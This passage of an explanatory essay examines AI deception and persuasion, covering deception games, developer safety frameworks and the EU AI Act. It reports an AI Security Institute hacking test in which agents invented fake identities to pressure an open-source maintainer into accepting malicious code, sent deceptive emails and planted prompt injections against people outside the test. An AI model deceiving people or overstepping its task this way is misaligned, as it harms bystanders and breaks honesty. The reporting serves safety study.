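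Another objection is that the listeners are often models, and a lie that fools a small Llama model may not fool a person. That limits what the games show about scams. The objection matters less for software agents, which are models that read emails and web pages and act on them. Anyone who can deceive such an agent may be able to misuse its access without fooling a person.

The stories in the games are also short. This may not matter for a scam, because a single fraudulent email can work. But a model that hides a mistake during a long project has to keep its account consistent for much longer than the games require.

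The most important difference may be that a player who gets caught loses nothing but the game. Outside, a lie pays on average only if

p × gain > (1 − p) × cost

where p is the chance that the lie works, and the cost is what the liar loses if it fails. If success brings in £1,000 and failure costs £1, a success rate of 0.1% is enough. If failure costs £100,000, the success rate has to exceed 99%. A scammer whom the police can't reach is close to the first case, and would gain more from cheap messages than from a slightly better liar. A company whose assistant lies to customers is closer to the second, so it has a strong reason to prevent this.

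Unlike both, the model itself pays no fine and loses no friends, in a game or outside one, so the games may be more realistic in this respect than they look. The consequences of getting caught can restrain the model only if its training or instructions make it act as though they mattered.

### Fake identities in a security test

In July 2026, models deceived real people while the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, was measuring their hacking ability. According to SecurityBrief UK, the institute tested seven models with internet access and with the filters against misuse turned off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations that were not part of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions the institute counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

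In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Scientific American reports that the agent, which ran on Mythos 5, researched the project's maintainers and created fake online identities, which it used to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer noticed that the code was malicious and refused.

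Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that agents sent deceptive emails and planted prompt injections, text written to make another AI system follow hidden instructions. GitHub, which hosts open-source projects, confirmed that this broke its terms of service. The institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), states that the attempts failed and, as far as the institute knows, caused no real-world harm.

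The institute wrote only of "potentially deceptive behaviours". But by the working definition, the message was a lie, because the agent had invented its sender and wanted the maintainer to believe that person was real. No game rules required the agent to lie, so the case is better evidence of a propensity to lie than a killer's alibi in a game. However, the task was hacking, where tricking people is a standard method, and the filters were off, so the case doesn't show that an ordinary assistant would lie to its own user.

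The incident shows how the four conditions fit together. The internet gave the agent access to the maintainer, the challenge gave it a motive, and the fake identities let it pressure the maintainer more than once. The attempt failed on the fourth condition because the maintainer checked the code.

Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but that average is a poor guide to any one model's rate because Mythos 5 took almost all the actions. Axios reports that the 19 actions came from "a few connected behaviors", so they don't amount to 19 separate decisions to deceive.

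None of this is evidence of an effect of size. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from different developers, which trained them differently.

### OpenAI drops persuasion from its framework

Several developers publish frameworks that determine which dangerous abilities they test for and which safeguards follow. Persuasion was one of four risk categories in the first version of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI removed it in the April 2025 version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025). By then, the company's recent models had reached the "medium" level for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

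The new framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks a risk closely if the risk meets five criteria:

- A plausible path leads from the ability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- The harm would be severe by the definition above.
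- The harm is new, meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with older tools.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly undo it.

OpenAI states that persuasion does not meet these criteria, but doesn't address each one. The experiments on people give this claim some support. Researchers can measure a change in opinion, but nobody has shown how large a change would lead to a thousand deaths, and most of the change fades. However, an election result stands after the opinions behind it have faded, so the harm could be hard to undo.

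Whether the harm is new is also open to dispute. Campaigns persuaded people long before language models existed, but Chen and colleagues found that the models had larger effects than campaign advertisements. On the minimum wage, the models moved 13.6% of participants, compared with an estimated 5.9% for a video. The video estimate comes from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two studies' participants, because a technical fault replaced the video in the new study with a blank page.

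OpenAI still restricts persuasion in other ways. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions rules for how its models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even a "research category", meaning a risk that the company studies but doesn't yet track closely.

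That list does include deception by the model itself. One entry covers models that undermine their safeguards, for instance by deceiving people. Another covers models that carry out long plans without human direction, including "successful social engineering attacks when needed". Social engineering means tricking people into giving access or approval, as the Mythos 5 agent tried to do with the maintainer. The 2025 framework therefore covers the second danger more than the first.

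### Google DeepMind sets a threshold for manipulation

By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably result in severe harm. The April 2026 version (Google DeepMind, 2026) keeps the threshold but still calls it exploratory.

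Google DeepMind also expects manipulation to cause harm slowly and thinks society can defend itself. It therefore does not demand very costly protection against theft of the model, but it still tests for manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses the model's abilities in harmful manipulation, hacking and weapons.

Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the threshold in November 2025. The test had 610 participants in the UK: 421 talked to a model instructed to persuade, and 189 read cards with arguments. Google DeepMind found that, on most measures, Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro had. Even if 421 people talked to each of the two models, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points, so a moderate improvement could have gone unnoticed. The company reports that the results were not close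 to the level that would trigger a warning, but doesn't give a number for that level.

The larger studies by Akbulut and colleagues raise doubts about how far the UK result applies elsewhere. The November test measured behaviour through petitions and donations. The later studies found the strongest effects in finance and the weakest in health. Part of this gap may come from the cards, which were unusually persuasive in the health studies. Participants in India also responded differently from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

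More manipulation did not reliably mean more influence. On public policy, the share of replies with manipulative tactics more than tripled when the model was told to manipulate people, but their beliefs and behaviour did not change significantly more. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less influence, while speaking ill of other groups was associated with more. These are correlations, and a model might appeal to fear because the participant is already resisting.

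A deeper problem is that the threshold refers to severe harm, which no ethical experiment can cause, so the researchers have to infer it from studies with small bonuses and invented food supplements. Google DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), acknowledges that behaviour in the lab doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

### The EU's test is harm

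The European Union's AI Act (2024) bans some manipulative uses of AI. As Akbulut and colleagues describe Article 5, the ban covers subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but only when these cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its results.

A ban of this kind should cover a chatbot that talks pensioners out of their savings. It is less clear whether it would cover one that shifts the opinions of thousands of voters by a few points, because no single voter suffers much. Akbulut and colleagues argue that small harms to individuals can add up to a large one for society. They also think manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it is an attempt to bypass their judgement, so developers should count attempts as well as results.

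In 2023, Park and colleagues proposed a much broader rule that would have regulators treat every AI system capable of deception as high risk or an unacceptable risk, whether or not it had harmed anyone. Almost any general-purpose chatbot would fall under that rule, because ordinary models lie in games when a prompt gives them a reason to.
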